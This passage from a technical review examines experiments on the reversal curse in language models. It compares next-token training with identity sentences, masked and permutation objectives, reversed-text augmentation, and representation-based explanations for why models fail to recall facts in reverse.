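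Ma and colleagues prove the general case by contradiction. For $N$ pairs, they show that a solution with $g\le 0$ would have a nuclear norm of at least $4N-2$, then give another solution that fits the data with a nuclear norm of at most $3N-1$.

The argument depends on the nuclear norm. For a single merged matrix, Huang and colleagues showed that gradient descent minimizes the Frobenius norm instead. In the example with identity sentences, the four numbers contribute $\sqrt{3+g^2}$ to the Frobenius norm, which is smallest at $g=0$. A model with a merged matrix would therefore fail on the reverse question even with the identity sentences.

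Identity sentences also make A a prediction target, which forward facts never do. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that masked training needs this to learn the reverse, but in Ma and colleagues' model, making A a target is not enough. If only Alice and Carol had identity sentences, both would be prediction targets, but Bob and Dan would never be inputs, so their rows would stay blank. If only Bob and Dan had them, $g=0$ would again be optimal. The reverse association appears only when the data fill the other three blocks.

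### The link to out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that were learned in training and do not appear in the prompt. For example, Huang and colleagues' model inferred people's languages from where they live. Ma and colleagues prove that the reversal task with identity sentences leads to the same minimization problem as an out-of-context reasoning task if the identity relation's embedding is halfway between those of the forward and reverse relations.

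The translation treats "Alice's husband" as a person. Training gives this person a name, Bob, and a wife, Alice. Training gives "Bob" only the name Bob. Since the two share a name, the model infers that they share a wife.

The same bias can produce false conclusions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on arbitrary pairings, such as a country and the programming language that its residents use. The models extended the pairings to people for whom they had learned only the country. In four of the five models, the programming language paired with the person's country ranked on average within 1.5 places of the top among ten candidates. A preference for shared patterns can therefore lead a model to fill in a reverse association even if it has not learned whether the relation has an inverse.

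### What the assumptions contribute

The embedding of "wife" as the negative of "husband" looks like the most suspicious assumption, because it makes the relations opposites before training starts. "Wife" never occurs in the theorem's training data, so if its embedding were independent of the others, it would add nothing to the logits. In the two-couple example, the model's answer would then depend on Bob's row alone. The highest entry in that row is 0.86, for Bob himself, so the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob, although Alice would still score 0.44 higher than Carol. The model therefore learns the pairing from the identity sentences but needs the negated embedding to identify a wife as one of the women.

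Ma and colleagues defend the negation as an idealization of what pretraining teaches, citing the result that word embeddings satisfy "king − man + woman ≈ queen". That result concerns differences between words and does not imply that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" point in opposite directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a consistent direction from a fact to its reverse in both masked and causal models. In the causal models, a linear classifier could not distinguish the step to the reversed fact from a step to an unrelated one. This is only indirect evidence against the assumption, because they compared internal states at the point where the model answers, not embeddings of relation words.

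Fixed attention is reasonable for a two-token prompt, where both tokens matter. In a real sentence, the model has to learn which words to attend to, and this could interfere with the bias towards a small nuclear norm. Huang and colleagues extended their negative result for merged matrices to trainable attention but left the same analysis for separate matrices to future work.

One-hot embeddings remove any prior similarity between entities and make every name a single token. The theorem also covers only one relation and its inverse. In Lin and colleagues' two-step experiments, identity sentences gave nearly perfect accuracy when each subject had one relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations per subject rose to nine.

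The proof also leaves open whether training reaches the minimum. The lemma behind both theorems guarantees only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum. Such a point need not be the minimum, as Lin, Chen and Xu acknowledge in *Identity Bridge*, the first version of their paper. Ma and colleagues' own test suggests that this did not matter in their setting. They trained the one-layer model on ten pairs, and its weights matched the predicted solution. The model learned to rank the correct answer first on every reverse question when trained with identity sentences, but stayed near its initial performance without them.

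### A pretrained model and 100 couples

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. They took real first names and paired them at random into 100 couples, so that the model could not know the pairs from pretraining. A second task used parents and children. For each couple, the training data contained three kinds of question and answer, which amount to these statements:

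- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (The team repeated this one six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

At test time, the model had to name the wife of Bob. It answered nearly 50% of these questions correctly on both tasks, averaged over three runs, though the abstract on Ma and colleagues' conference page gives 40%. A model fine-tuned only on "The husband of Alice is Bob" stayed at about 0%, although its training loss also fell to zero.

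The method is named after the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", but the model never learned the reverse facts when this sentence replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". In about 60% of cases, it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. The one-layer model would make the same mistake if "wife" had an independent embedding, and "wife" never appears in this version of the data.

This failure also makes it harder to apply the theory to pretrained models. Lin and colleagues argue that such models already have something like an identity bridge, because pretraining teaches them to repeat text. If that were enough, fine-tuning on forward facts alone should teach them the reverse, but it does not. One possible reason is that a pretrained model can repeat "Alice" by copying it from the prompt, without storing the weight from Alice to Alice that the proof relies on.

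Copying was also a problem in the successful version. Training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" rewards a model for repeating the name that follows "wife of". Within a few training steps, the model gave "Bob" as Bob's wife almost every time. The rate of this error fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose. Ma and colleagues call this shortcut the main limitation of their method. Repeating the forward facts helped, and six repetitions gave the highest accuracy of the versions they tried.

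Accuracy depended heavily on name length, falling from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers such as 34 to 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Ma and colleagues note that *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* also reports better reversal for entities with fewer tokens. Their theory covers only single tokens and does not explain the drop.

Weight decay also affected accuracy, as the theory would suggest, since it too favours a small nuclear norm when a model multiplies separate matrices. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, peaked at 55% at 0.30 and fell to 33% at 0.45. The 50% figure comes from a carefully tuned set-up, in which the team chose the best of six learning rates and three weight-decay settings and kept all the sentences about one couple in the same batch.

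Bob never comes before Alice in the training data, but the identity sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" comes close to a reversed fact. The forward sentences train the model to identify Alice's husband as Bob. If the model represents "Alice's husband" much as it represents "Bob", the identity sentence trains it to predict "Alice" from a representation that stands for Bob. The loss still never scores "Alice" after the name "Bob", so the result refutes the view that a next-token model must see the reverse order to learn it. The result does not show that the model learned a general rule about marriage, because every couple in the test had its own identity sentence.

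Lin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that models would learn a general rule. When they kept only some of the identity sentences, accuracy on two-step questions closely followed the share they kept, so their models seem to have needed each entity's own sentence. Ma and colleagues did not test whether a model could reverse a new couple's marriage from the forward statement alone.

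## Experiments that replace the objective

If next-token training fails on reverse questions because it never trains a model to predict A from B, a model trained on the same data with a loss that includes this prediction should succeed. Kitouni and colleagues tested this on tasks ranging from random strings to Wikipedia articles. They compared next-token training with masking at fixed rates and with masking at rates drawn uniformly at random, which amounts to training on every ordering of the tokens.

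### Keys and values

The simplest task uses pairs of a key and a value, both short strings of tokens, with each string having its own tokens. In a forward query, the model is given the key and must produce the value. In a backward query, it is given the value and must produce the key. Each model was trained on all the pairs and some of the queries, then tested on queries it had not seen.

| Training | Forward | Backward |
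|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token, with a token-reversed copy of each text | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at 40% | 17% | 16% |
| Masking at 85% | 27% | 28% |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% |
| Permutation training | 100% | 100% |

Next-token training produced a complete reversal curse, even though the training data contained answers to other backward queries. Adding copies of the text with the tokens reversed did not help, as expected from the probability argument for names that span several tokens. Uniform-rate masking and permutation training both solved the task. In permutation training, the model predicts the tokens one at a time in random orders.

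Masking at a fixed rate removed the difference between the two directions, but only because the model did badly in both. The main text calls the scores exact match, while an appendix calls them per-token accuracy. String length cannot fully explain the low scores, because each string in the team's example has two tokens, so a 40% rate hides a whole key in about one case in six. The poor score at that rate better fits the team's other explanation, that fixed-rate masking prepares a model poorly for answering a short prompt.

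### Relations that hold in only one direction

A model could pass the retrieval test by treating every relation as symmetric, even though "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping A and B when the fact does not support it tests for unwarranted reversal, not recall.

Kitouni and colleagues added a third entity, so that each example had the form "A ⇒ B ⇒ C". A model should answer C when asked what B leads to, and A when asked what leads to B. A model that ignored the direction of the arrows could not tell which answer was correct.

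| Training | Forward | Backward | Answered with the wrong neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, with reversed copies that keep names intact | 54% | 53% | 44% |
| The same, with markers around the reversed copies | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at 15% | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| Masking at 40% | 77% | 35% | 1% |
| Masking at 85% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first row shows how reversed data can mislead a model. Without a marker, a reversed copy probably looks like an ordinary statement that C leads to B and B leads to A, so the model learns two conflicting answers and gives each about half the time. Adding markers to the reversed copies removes this conflict.

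Uniform-rate masking needed no markers and produced no such errors, so it did not create the false symmetry that Zhu and colleagues feared from symmetric losses.

### Names from birth dates

The next test used biographies of 10,000 fictional people. The backward question gives a birth date and asks for the person's full name. Next-token models answered all the forward questions and none of the backward ones, with or without reversed tokens. Fixed-rate masking never exceeded 8% accuracy in either direction. Uniform-rate masking reached 100% forwards and 68% backwards, and permutation training reached 100% and 72%.

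Backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had levelled off. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that random masking may rarely produce the pattern needed for the backward question. If so, choosing the masks more carefully could speed up learning considerably.

### Passages from Wikipedia

The team also built WikiReversal, a dataset of real Wikipedia passages with annotated facts, such as Agostino Magliani's birth in Laurino. They kept only facts whose two entities appear in the passage in the same order as in the annotation. They used templates to generate a forward question ("Where was Agostino Magliani born?") and a backward one ("Who was born in Laurino?") for each fact, and discarded questions with more than one answer in the dataset. They trained the models on all the passages and 80% of each kind of question.

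The team split the questions into training and test sets in two ways. In the first, they kept both questions about a fact in the same set. In the second, they split forward and backward questions independently, so when a model was tested on a question, it had usually seen the opposite question about the same fact in training.

| Model | Forward, split together | Backward, split together | Forward, split independently | Backward, split independently |
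|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, trained from scratch | 14% | 4.3% | 28% | 6.2% |
| Masking at 15%, trained from scratch | 3.4% | 2.7% | 29% | 10% |
| Uniform-rate masking, trained from scratch | 11% | 7.9% | 66% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with next-token loss | 21% | 5.2% | 20% | 9.0% |

When the passage was the only source of the fact, uniform-rate masking had the best backward score, but it beat the next-token model by only 3.6 points and scored 3 points lower on forward questions. Kitouni and colleagues do not call this a success and suspect that the task needs larger models. The uniform-rate model's accuracy was still rising in both directions after 300,000 steps. Mistral 7B, a pretrained model about 70 times as large, had roughly the same backward accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned almost nothing in that direction.

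The independent split is the clearer test of reversal, because a training question states the fact briefly and without distractions. On this split, the model trained with uniform-rate masking answered 46% of backward questions correctly, and the next-token model answered 6.2%. The next-token model's forward score also doubled, which is harder to explain because the extra training questions mention the two entities in the opposite of the order needed.

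### What else differed between the models

The models differed in architecture as well as objective, so architecture could explain part of each gap. For uniform-rate masking, Kitouni and colleagues used an encoder–decoder, in which one part of the network reads the visible tokens and another makes the predictions. They also tested every objective on this architecture, which is reassuring, but they don't report separate scores for those runs.

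Two other explanations, training time and weight decay, are easier to exclude. On the key–value task, uniform-rate and next-token training took the same time, about 559 minutes on eight GPUs. Weight decay affected reversal in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it cannot explain the uniform-rate model's advantage on WikiReversal, because that model was trained without it.

The team also tried a planning task with no reversed facts. Several paths lead away from one starting point, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. After the first step, every later step follows from the one before, so next-token training can teach the easy steps without teaching the model to look ahead. The next-token model chose the right path 50% of the time, which is chance here, while uniform-rate masking reached 100%. The choice of prediction targets therefore also matters for tasks other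 than predicting A from B.

### Reversing the text instead of changing the loss

Golovneva and colleagues add reversed copies of the training text, which supplies the missing prediction without changing the loss. Their simplest test paired made-up names of two, three or five words. The training data contained every forward statement and half of the backward ones, and the models had to complete the other half.

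| Reversed copy | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probability argument predicts this pattern, except for the 95.8% for two-word names. A model trained on fully reversed words should be unable to begin a name that appeared only backwards in its training data. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model has to convert a reversed name into a normal one, which may be manageable for short names. Kitouni and colleagues got 0% from reversed tokens on their version of the task, where strings had no tokens in common. The lack of shared tokens may have prevented the model from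 learning a general way to convert reversed strings.

Synthetic biographies gave a sharper result, in which the model's ability to recall a name depended on which token the answer had to start with. When training reversed the order of every word, the model learned to start with the last name. It could recover a person's last name from six biographical details 99.3% of the time, but it never produced the full name. When the reversal kept names intact, the model produced the full name 99.0% of the time. It gave the last name alone only 0.3% of the time, because it had only ever written the last name after the first.

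Accuracy also depended on how many details the question gave. With intact names, it fell to 87.8% when the question gave three details and to zero when it gave only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name comes after nearly all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from them together. Random masking sometimes hides most of the details, which may be why uniform-rate masking reached 68% from the birth date. The comparison is rough because Golovneva and colleagues used 100,000 people, many of whom presumably shared a birth date. This lowers the highest possible score, though not to zero.

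Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on reversed copies of Berglund and colleagues' sentences about fictional people, with names kept intact, raised reverse accuracy from 0% to 89.7% when the answer was a name. Accuracy was only 6.0% when the answer was a description, because the method reversed the word order within descriptions. It rose to 70.0% when the method instead reversed the order of random segments and left the words within each segment in order. These segments were up to 25 tokens, long enough to hold a description.

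The effect also appeared in ordinary pretraining, but it was small. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent, counting a question as solved if any of ten attempts was right. Adding reversed copies of the training text raised the score to 10.4%, from 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation. Only 5% of the reversed text kept names intact, because detecting names takes a lot of computation.

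*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) uses a second language model to divide each sentence into its smallest meaningful units, then trains on those units in new orders. Models trained this way did nearly as well on reverse questions as on forward ones. But reordered text may simply state the reverse fact, and Lv and colleagues object that such training encourages a model to memorize reversed data without improving its reasoning. The result is still just as informative about the cause, because training used the usual next-token loss throughout, so the improvement came from changing which predictions that loss scored.

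### Filling in blanks

Lv and colleagues compared training objectives using GLM, a model that can learn either by next-token prediction or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned two sizes of GLM with each objective on facts that put a person's name before the description.

BICO adapts Llama models, which normally have a causal mask. It hides 15% of the tokens, lets attention run in both directions and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens. Half of the training steps still use next-token prediction so that the model keeps its ability to write. At test time, the model goes back to causal attention.

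| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Description from name (trained order) | Name from description (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next-token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM 2B | Blank-filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next-token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM 10B | Blank-filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next-token | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama 7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 13B | Next-token | 58.7% | 0% |
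| Llama 13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

GLM's pretraining taught it to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, but it scored 0% when it learned the new facts by next-token prediction. That pretraining was therefore not enough, and the objective used to learn the facts made the difference.

These comparisons change attention as well as the objective, since both blank-filling and BICO let a model see later tokens. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that bidirectional attention alone is not enough to overcome the reversal curse. T5, a 3-billion-parameter model whose encoder attends in both directions, scored 0% on reverse questions after fine-tuning on Berglund and colleagues' data. The paper's own masked diffusion model, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 92% when the answer was a name and 37% when it was a description.

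Several of these methods do poorly when they must produce a description from a name. When Lv and colleagues trained on facts that put the description first, neither blank-filling nor BICO got more than 1.7% of the descriptions exactly right in reverse, although BICO made the correct description more probable. They speculate that pretraining teaches a model to expect many descriptions for one name. This obstacle can be at least partly overcome, since masked diffusion reached 37% and reversed segments reached 70%. Exact matching is also a strict test for long answers.

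The scoring method can also bias the comparison in the other direction. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT scored about 99% on reversed facts, but only after the task was changed to classification. Choosing among known labels is much easier than writing a name, and the paper cautions against comparing the result directly with GPT-3's.

### Reconstructing masked passages with a causal model

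Changing the objective while keeping the causal mask is a more direct way to separate their effects. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, using four autoregressive chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each training prompt contains an instruction to restore a passage and the passage itself, with between 5% and 95% of its tokens hidden. The response is the original passage, and only its tokens count towards the loss. The model still predicts them from left to right, so when the prompt hides A but shows B, the model has to write A with B already in its context.

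The team tested the models on direct questions, with no masked text, about Berglund and colleagues' fictional people, 100 synthetic biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles on events in 2025. The scores below are for Llama-3.1 8B and measure the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer, which is more lenient than exact matching.

| Fine-tuning | People, name first: forward | People, name first: backward | Biographies: forward | Biographies: backward | Wikipedia: forward | Wikipedia: backward |
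|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 37.4% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Plain text and paraphrases | 91.0% | 0.4% | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Masked passages | 65.8% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Masked passages and paraphrases | 96.9% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 79.4% |

Masked passages improved recall in both directions, so comparing the plain-text row with the masked row exaggerates the effect on reversal. Comparing the two rows with paraphrases is fairer, because the model recalled the fictional people well in the forward direction in both. It scored 91.0% forward and 0.4% in reverse with plain text, and 96.9% and 99.6% with masked passages. The other three models showed the same pattern. All the scores are slightly inflated because the team picked the checkpoint with the best test results in each run.

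Without paraphrases, LLaDA, the masked diffusion model with attention in both directions, scored 91.3% on the fictional people in the reverse direction. The masked Llama scored slightly higher, at 94.9%, so attention in both directions gave no visible advantage in this test.

Two controls narrow down the reason for the improvement. When the team replaced the masked passage in the prompt with random tokens, accuracy fell back to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so a longer or more varied prompt is not enough. The method also failed when they left the passage unmasked. The model still had to write A with B in its context, but it could copy A from the prompt instead of recalling it. The training signal is therefore useful only if A is hidden in the prompt and the model has to predict it.

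Paraphrases of the Wikipedia articles provide further evidence that order matters. Under ordinary fine-tuning, paraphrases that kept the order of information raised Llama 8B's backward score from 28.2% to 39.6%, while paraphrases that changed the order raised it to 62.8%. Forward scores were almost the same, at 68.5% and 72.1% respectively.

Pan and colleagues also tried reversed copies with names kept intact, following Golovneva and colleagues, but scored only 12.5% on the fictional people in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues had reported 89.7% with a different model. The later test used no paraphrases, which may explain some of the gap, but the results differ too much to rank this method against masked fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning needs about twice as much computation per step because each passage appears twice, but it made up for this by learning in fewer steps.

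The results on masking rates differ from those of Kitouni and colleagues. In fine-tuning, fixed rates of 50% and 75% worked as well as random ones for both LLaDA and the causal models. Pan and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model needs varied rates to learn how to restore text, but that a suitable fixed rate is then enough to teach it new facts. BICO's success with 15% fits this view. The results for BERT are harder to explain. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li write in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) that BERT-like models struggle to recall facts even in the forward direction because of their masking loss. Yet in the experiments of Coda-Forno and colleagues, BERT fine-tuned with 15% masking correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions about fictional celebrities. A fixed rate therefore hurts performance in some set-ups, but it does not rule out reversal.

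### A masked model that reverses less well

*DiffER* presents what looks like a counterexample. Its experiment continued the pretraining of LLaDA on about 1,500 statements of the form "A's parent is B". A second stage taught the model to answer the matching question, "A's parent is whom?", always with A visible and B as the answer. The model then got these scores:

| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
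|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

Accuracy falls by half from the best forward question to the best reverse one, and *DiffER* concludes that masked models still suffer from the reversal curse. But another forward question, "Whose child is A?", has the same answer as the best forward question and scored lower than one of the reverse questions, so much of the loss must come from unfamiliar wording. The second stage probably added to the loss by training the model to produce only parents.

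The paper's remedy hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts and examples of inverse relations. It raised the score only from 46.7% to 49.8%. Even without this remedy, the score was far above the near-zero results of next-token models. The experiment is better evidence that masked training leaves recall sensitive to phrasing than that it leaves the original reversal curse in place.

### Taking the signal away

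The studies so far add the missing training signal, and reversal improves. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested the opposite by keeping masked training but never masking A, so the model never had to recall it. If masking helps for some other reason, such as attention in both directions or more varied inputs, reversal should still work.

The experiments used standard masked prediction, with attention in both directions, and the masked-copy method of Pan and colleagues, with a causal mask. Most benchmarks trained the models on some facts in both orders, to teach them that the relation was reversible, and held out the reverse of the other facts.

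| Dataset | Masked prediction | Causal model with masked copies | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't compare the objectives fairly on the last two datasets, because masked prediction used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the causal method used Gemma 3, with 4 billion. In the third column, which is the important one, the models still received A and B together and were still trained to restore other tokens, but they no longer recalled any of the held-back facts in reverse.

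Unlike the positive results, this shows that a model in these settings needs training that makes it recall A from a context containing B. Masked copies succeeded, which also confirms that a model with a causal mask can learn from such training. But the requirement does not hold for all training, since a next-token model learned some reverse answers from Ma and colleagues' identity sentences by an indirect route that was absent here.

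A missing link from B to A may not fully explain the 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a masked model on forward sentences, masking A and the relation but never B. They then tested whether the model could produce B in the forward direction, the same direction as in training. Accuracy was again 0%, even though B had been visible in every training example and had helped the model predict A. The team calls this a prediction bias, meaning that a model does not learn to generate tokens it is never trained to predict.

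The model fails the forward question when the target for B is removed and the reverse question when the target for A is removed, so reading direction alone does not explain the failure. Some of each failure may come from a general bias against tokens that were never targets, as in Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer experiment.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then varied which parts of the three-token facts they hid. The causal model with masked copies had some success in reverse with every variant that sometimes hid A, and none with the others. Hiding only A was not enough for masked prediction, which worked reliably only when they hid both A and B. One likely reason is that only the masked-prediction model has to carry over what it learned from a B on the right.

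### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that a model that answers in both directions stores two facts, one for each direction, rather than a single fact it can read either way.

They first ruled out the simplest kind of single fact, an association between two words. One sentence in the nonsense dataset was "femp are more dangerous than glon". A model that had only linked the two words would complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", which is false. None of the successful models did this on either dataset tested. These models produced A after B only when the relation was right, whereas in the one-layer model of Jeon and colleagues the association applies whatever the relation.

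The team recorded the activity of the hidden layers just before the model answered. They measured the angle between the vector for a fact and the vectors for its reverse and for other facts, averaging over 20 facts. With both training methods, the reverse was far from the original. With masked prediction, it was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

The distance between the two states is only weak evidence, because they have to produce different answers, B in one case and A in the other, and would differ somewhat even if both drew on one stored fact. The team therefore also tested whether the change from a fact to its reverse had a recognizable direction. They subtracted the reverse state from the original and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the result from the difference between the states for two separate facts.

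The classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact in the causal models, or from a step to another fact with the same A under masked prediction. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this to mean that the models look up the reverse as a separate entry and do not derive it from the original. However, their two analyses disagree about which models group facts more strongly by A. The distances suggest that the causal models do, while the classifier results suggest that masked prediction does.

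The team acknowledges that a linear classifier could miss a nonlinear rule for reversing facts. It could also miss some linear rules, because with two groups of equal size, logistic regression can do better than chance only if the groups have different averages. Suppose that reversing a fact always swapped the first and second halves of its vector, which is a linear rule. If both halves had the same average, the differences between facts and their reversals would average to zero, as they would between unrelated facts, and the classifier would miss the rule.

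Kitouni and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion from their three-entity task. They reduced the models' internal representations to two dimensions and plotted them. The next-token model's entities fell into disconnected groups, while the uniform-rate model's entities formed a more regular pattern across both training and test examples. They described this pattern as a form of translation symmetry, in which related entities are separated by similar shifts. But the two plotted dimensions captured only 15.4% of the variation in the uniform-rate model's representations, and the plots compare entities, not the forward and reverse versions of a fact.

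## Experiments that keep next-token prediction and test for reversal

If next-token training were enough to cause the reversal curse, no model trained that way should answer reverse questions about facts it has seen in only one order. Ma and colleagues found a partial exception using identity sentences, but the sentences that worked best came close to stating the reversed facts. Other experiments add nothing about the tested facts. They show the model many other facts in both orders and test whether it learns from those that facts can be reversed.

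### One embedding per entity

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether a standard transformer can learn that two relations are inverses when it does not have to process names. They gave every entity and every relation its own trainable embedding, so "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" became a sequence of three symbols. They trained the model to predict the third symbol from the first two, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

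The data had six pairs of inverse relations and two separate sets of entities. Training included every fact about the first set in both directions, to teach the rule. It included each fact about the second set in one randomly chosen direction, and the team kept the other direction for the test. The first set had between 2,500 and 100,000 entities, and the second was three-fifths as large.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank. For each test question, the model ranks all candidates by probability, and the question scores one divided by the rank of the correct answer. That gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth. The average over all questions came out as follows:

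| Layers | 2,500 entities | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Random ranking would score below 0.01. A question scores at most 1/2 when the correct entity is not ranked first, so even the lowest score, 0.810, means the model ranked the correct entity first for at least 62% of the questions. The highest score means it did so for at least 95%. The team trained for three million steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on the test questions. Choosing the checkpoint this way inflates the scores somewhat but cannot explain results this far above chance.

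The one-layer models did about as well as the deeper ones, although Zhu and colleagues had proved that a one-layer transformer cannot reverse held-out facts. Their proof treats the effective weights as a table whose rows train separately, so examples of reversal cannot help the model reverse other facts. An ordinary one-layer transformer shares parameters across all the facts, so the examples can help.

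In the version with 50,000 training entities, Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name. Ten entities shared each token. Standard language models trained on these sequences got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, regardless of their depth or whether they used the same embeddings for input and output tokens.

In both versions, the loss had no term for the reversed form of any tested fact, so the lack of that term cannot explain why one version succeeded and the other failed. But the change to names both made them longer and made entities share tokens. Testing two-token names with no tokens in common would separate these effects.

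### Inconsistent and entangled representations

The first cause Wang and Sun propose is inconsistency. When a model reads "Mary Stone" as the subject of a sentence, its lower layers combine the tokens into an internal vector for the person. When the model is about to write "Mary Stone" as an answer, its upper layers produce a vector that leads to those tokens. Next-token training does not require the two vectors to match, so what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer may stay separate from what it learns about her as a subject.

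The version without names largely avoids this problem. Its loss compares the model's prediction with the embeddings of all the concepts, so the same vector apparently represents an entity in both roles.

The other proposed cause is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Suppose a layer forms the vectors $a$ and $b$ for two entities by adding up trainable vectors $v_i$, one for each hidden unit:

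$$a=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,\qquad b=\sum_i\beta_i v_i$$

$\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ measure how active unit $i$ is when the model reads each name. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to $a$ and $b$. Both entities use the same $v_i$, so the gradient for $v_i$ is $\alpha_i g_a+\beta_i g_b$. If the activations stay fixed, a step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2 g_a-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,g_b$$

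The first term is the update for $a$ given by the loss. The second is a share of the update for $b$, and this share grows with the overlap between the two activation patterns. If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap is 0.3, $a$ also receives 30% of the update for $b$. Two people called Smith are likely to have overlapping patterns because the model processes their shared surname in the same way.

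The derivation leaves out residual connections and bias terms, and it shows that interference occurs but not that it prevents reversal. The same derivation applies to forward facts, which the models learn without difficulty, possibly because the loss scores forward answers. Further training can then correct errors that interference causes in those answers, but no loss term would correct a reverse answer. If this inference is correct, entanglement and the training objective are joint causes.

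### Predicting concepts instead of tokens

To test for inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict an internal vector for the answer instead of its tokens. The design follows the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a proposal for models that predict encoded inputs instead of raw ones. A recognition module turns each two-token name into a vector. A semantic module takes the vectors for the first entity and the relation and predicts the second entity's vector. The loss is lower when the prediction is closer to the correct entity's vector than to the vectors of other concepts in the same batch.

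An entity now has the same vector as an answer and as a subject, since the recognition module supplies both. The loss still runs in one direction, from the first entity to the second. This model did learn to reverse facts, but less well as it became deeper. The average ranking scores over three runs were:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
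|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The decline with depth and the effect of shared names both fit the idea that interference builds up from layer to layer. When 20 entities shared each token instead of 10, the scores of some deeper models fell almost to zero.

The team then replaced the recognition module with a memory layer, which has a very wide hidden layer and activates only a few units for each name, so different names hardly interfere with one another. Reversal improved greatly. Widening an ordinary module to almost the same number of parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million) helped only a little, so capacity was not the main obstacle. A standard next-token transformer with a memory layer still failed. Separating the entities was therefore not enough as long as the model could represent the same entity differently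 as subject and as answer.

These results support both proposed causes, but they come from a model built for the task. Wang and Sun had to specify where the concept vectors are, and their memory layer relies on every name referring to a different concept, so synonyms would cause problems. The test is also easier than ordinary recall because the model only has to rank known entities rather than write a name. Strictly speaking, JEPA also changes the objective, though it doesn't add any prediction of A from B.

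### Invented families and weight decay

Kim and colleagues kept both ordinary names and the next-token loss in their experiment on invented families. They trained each 206-million-parameter model on facts about 1,000 families of ten people. The training data included all 36 family relations for half of the families but omitted the 12 about fathers and mothers for the other half. For example, the training data might include "Cody Scott Wall daughter Jamie Scott Wall", and the test would require the model to complete "Jamie Scott Wall father".

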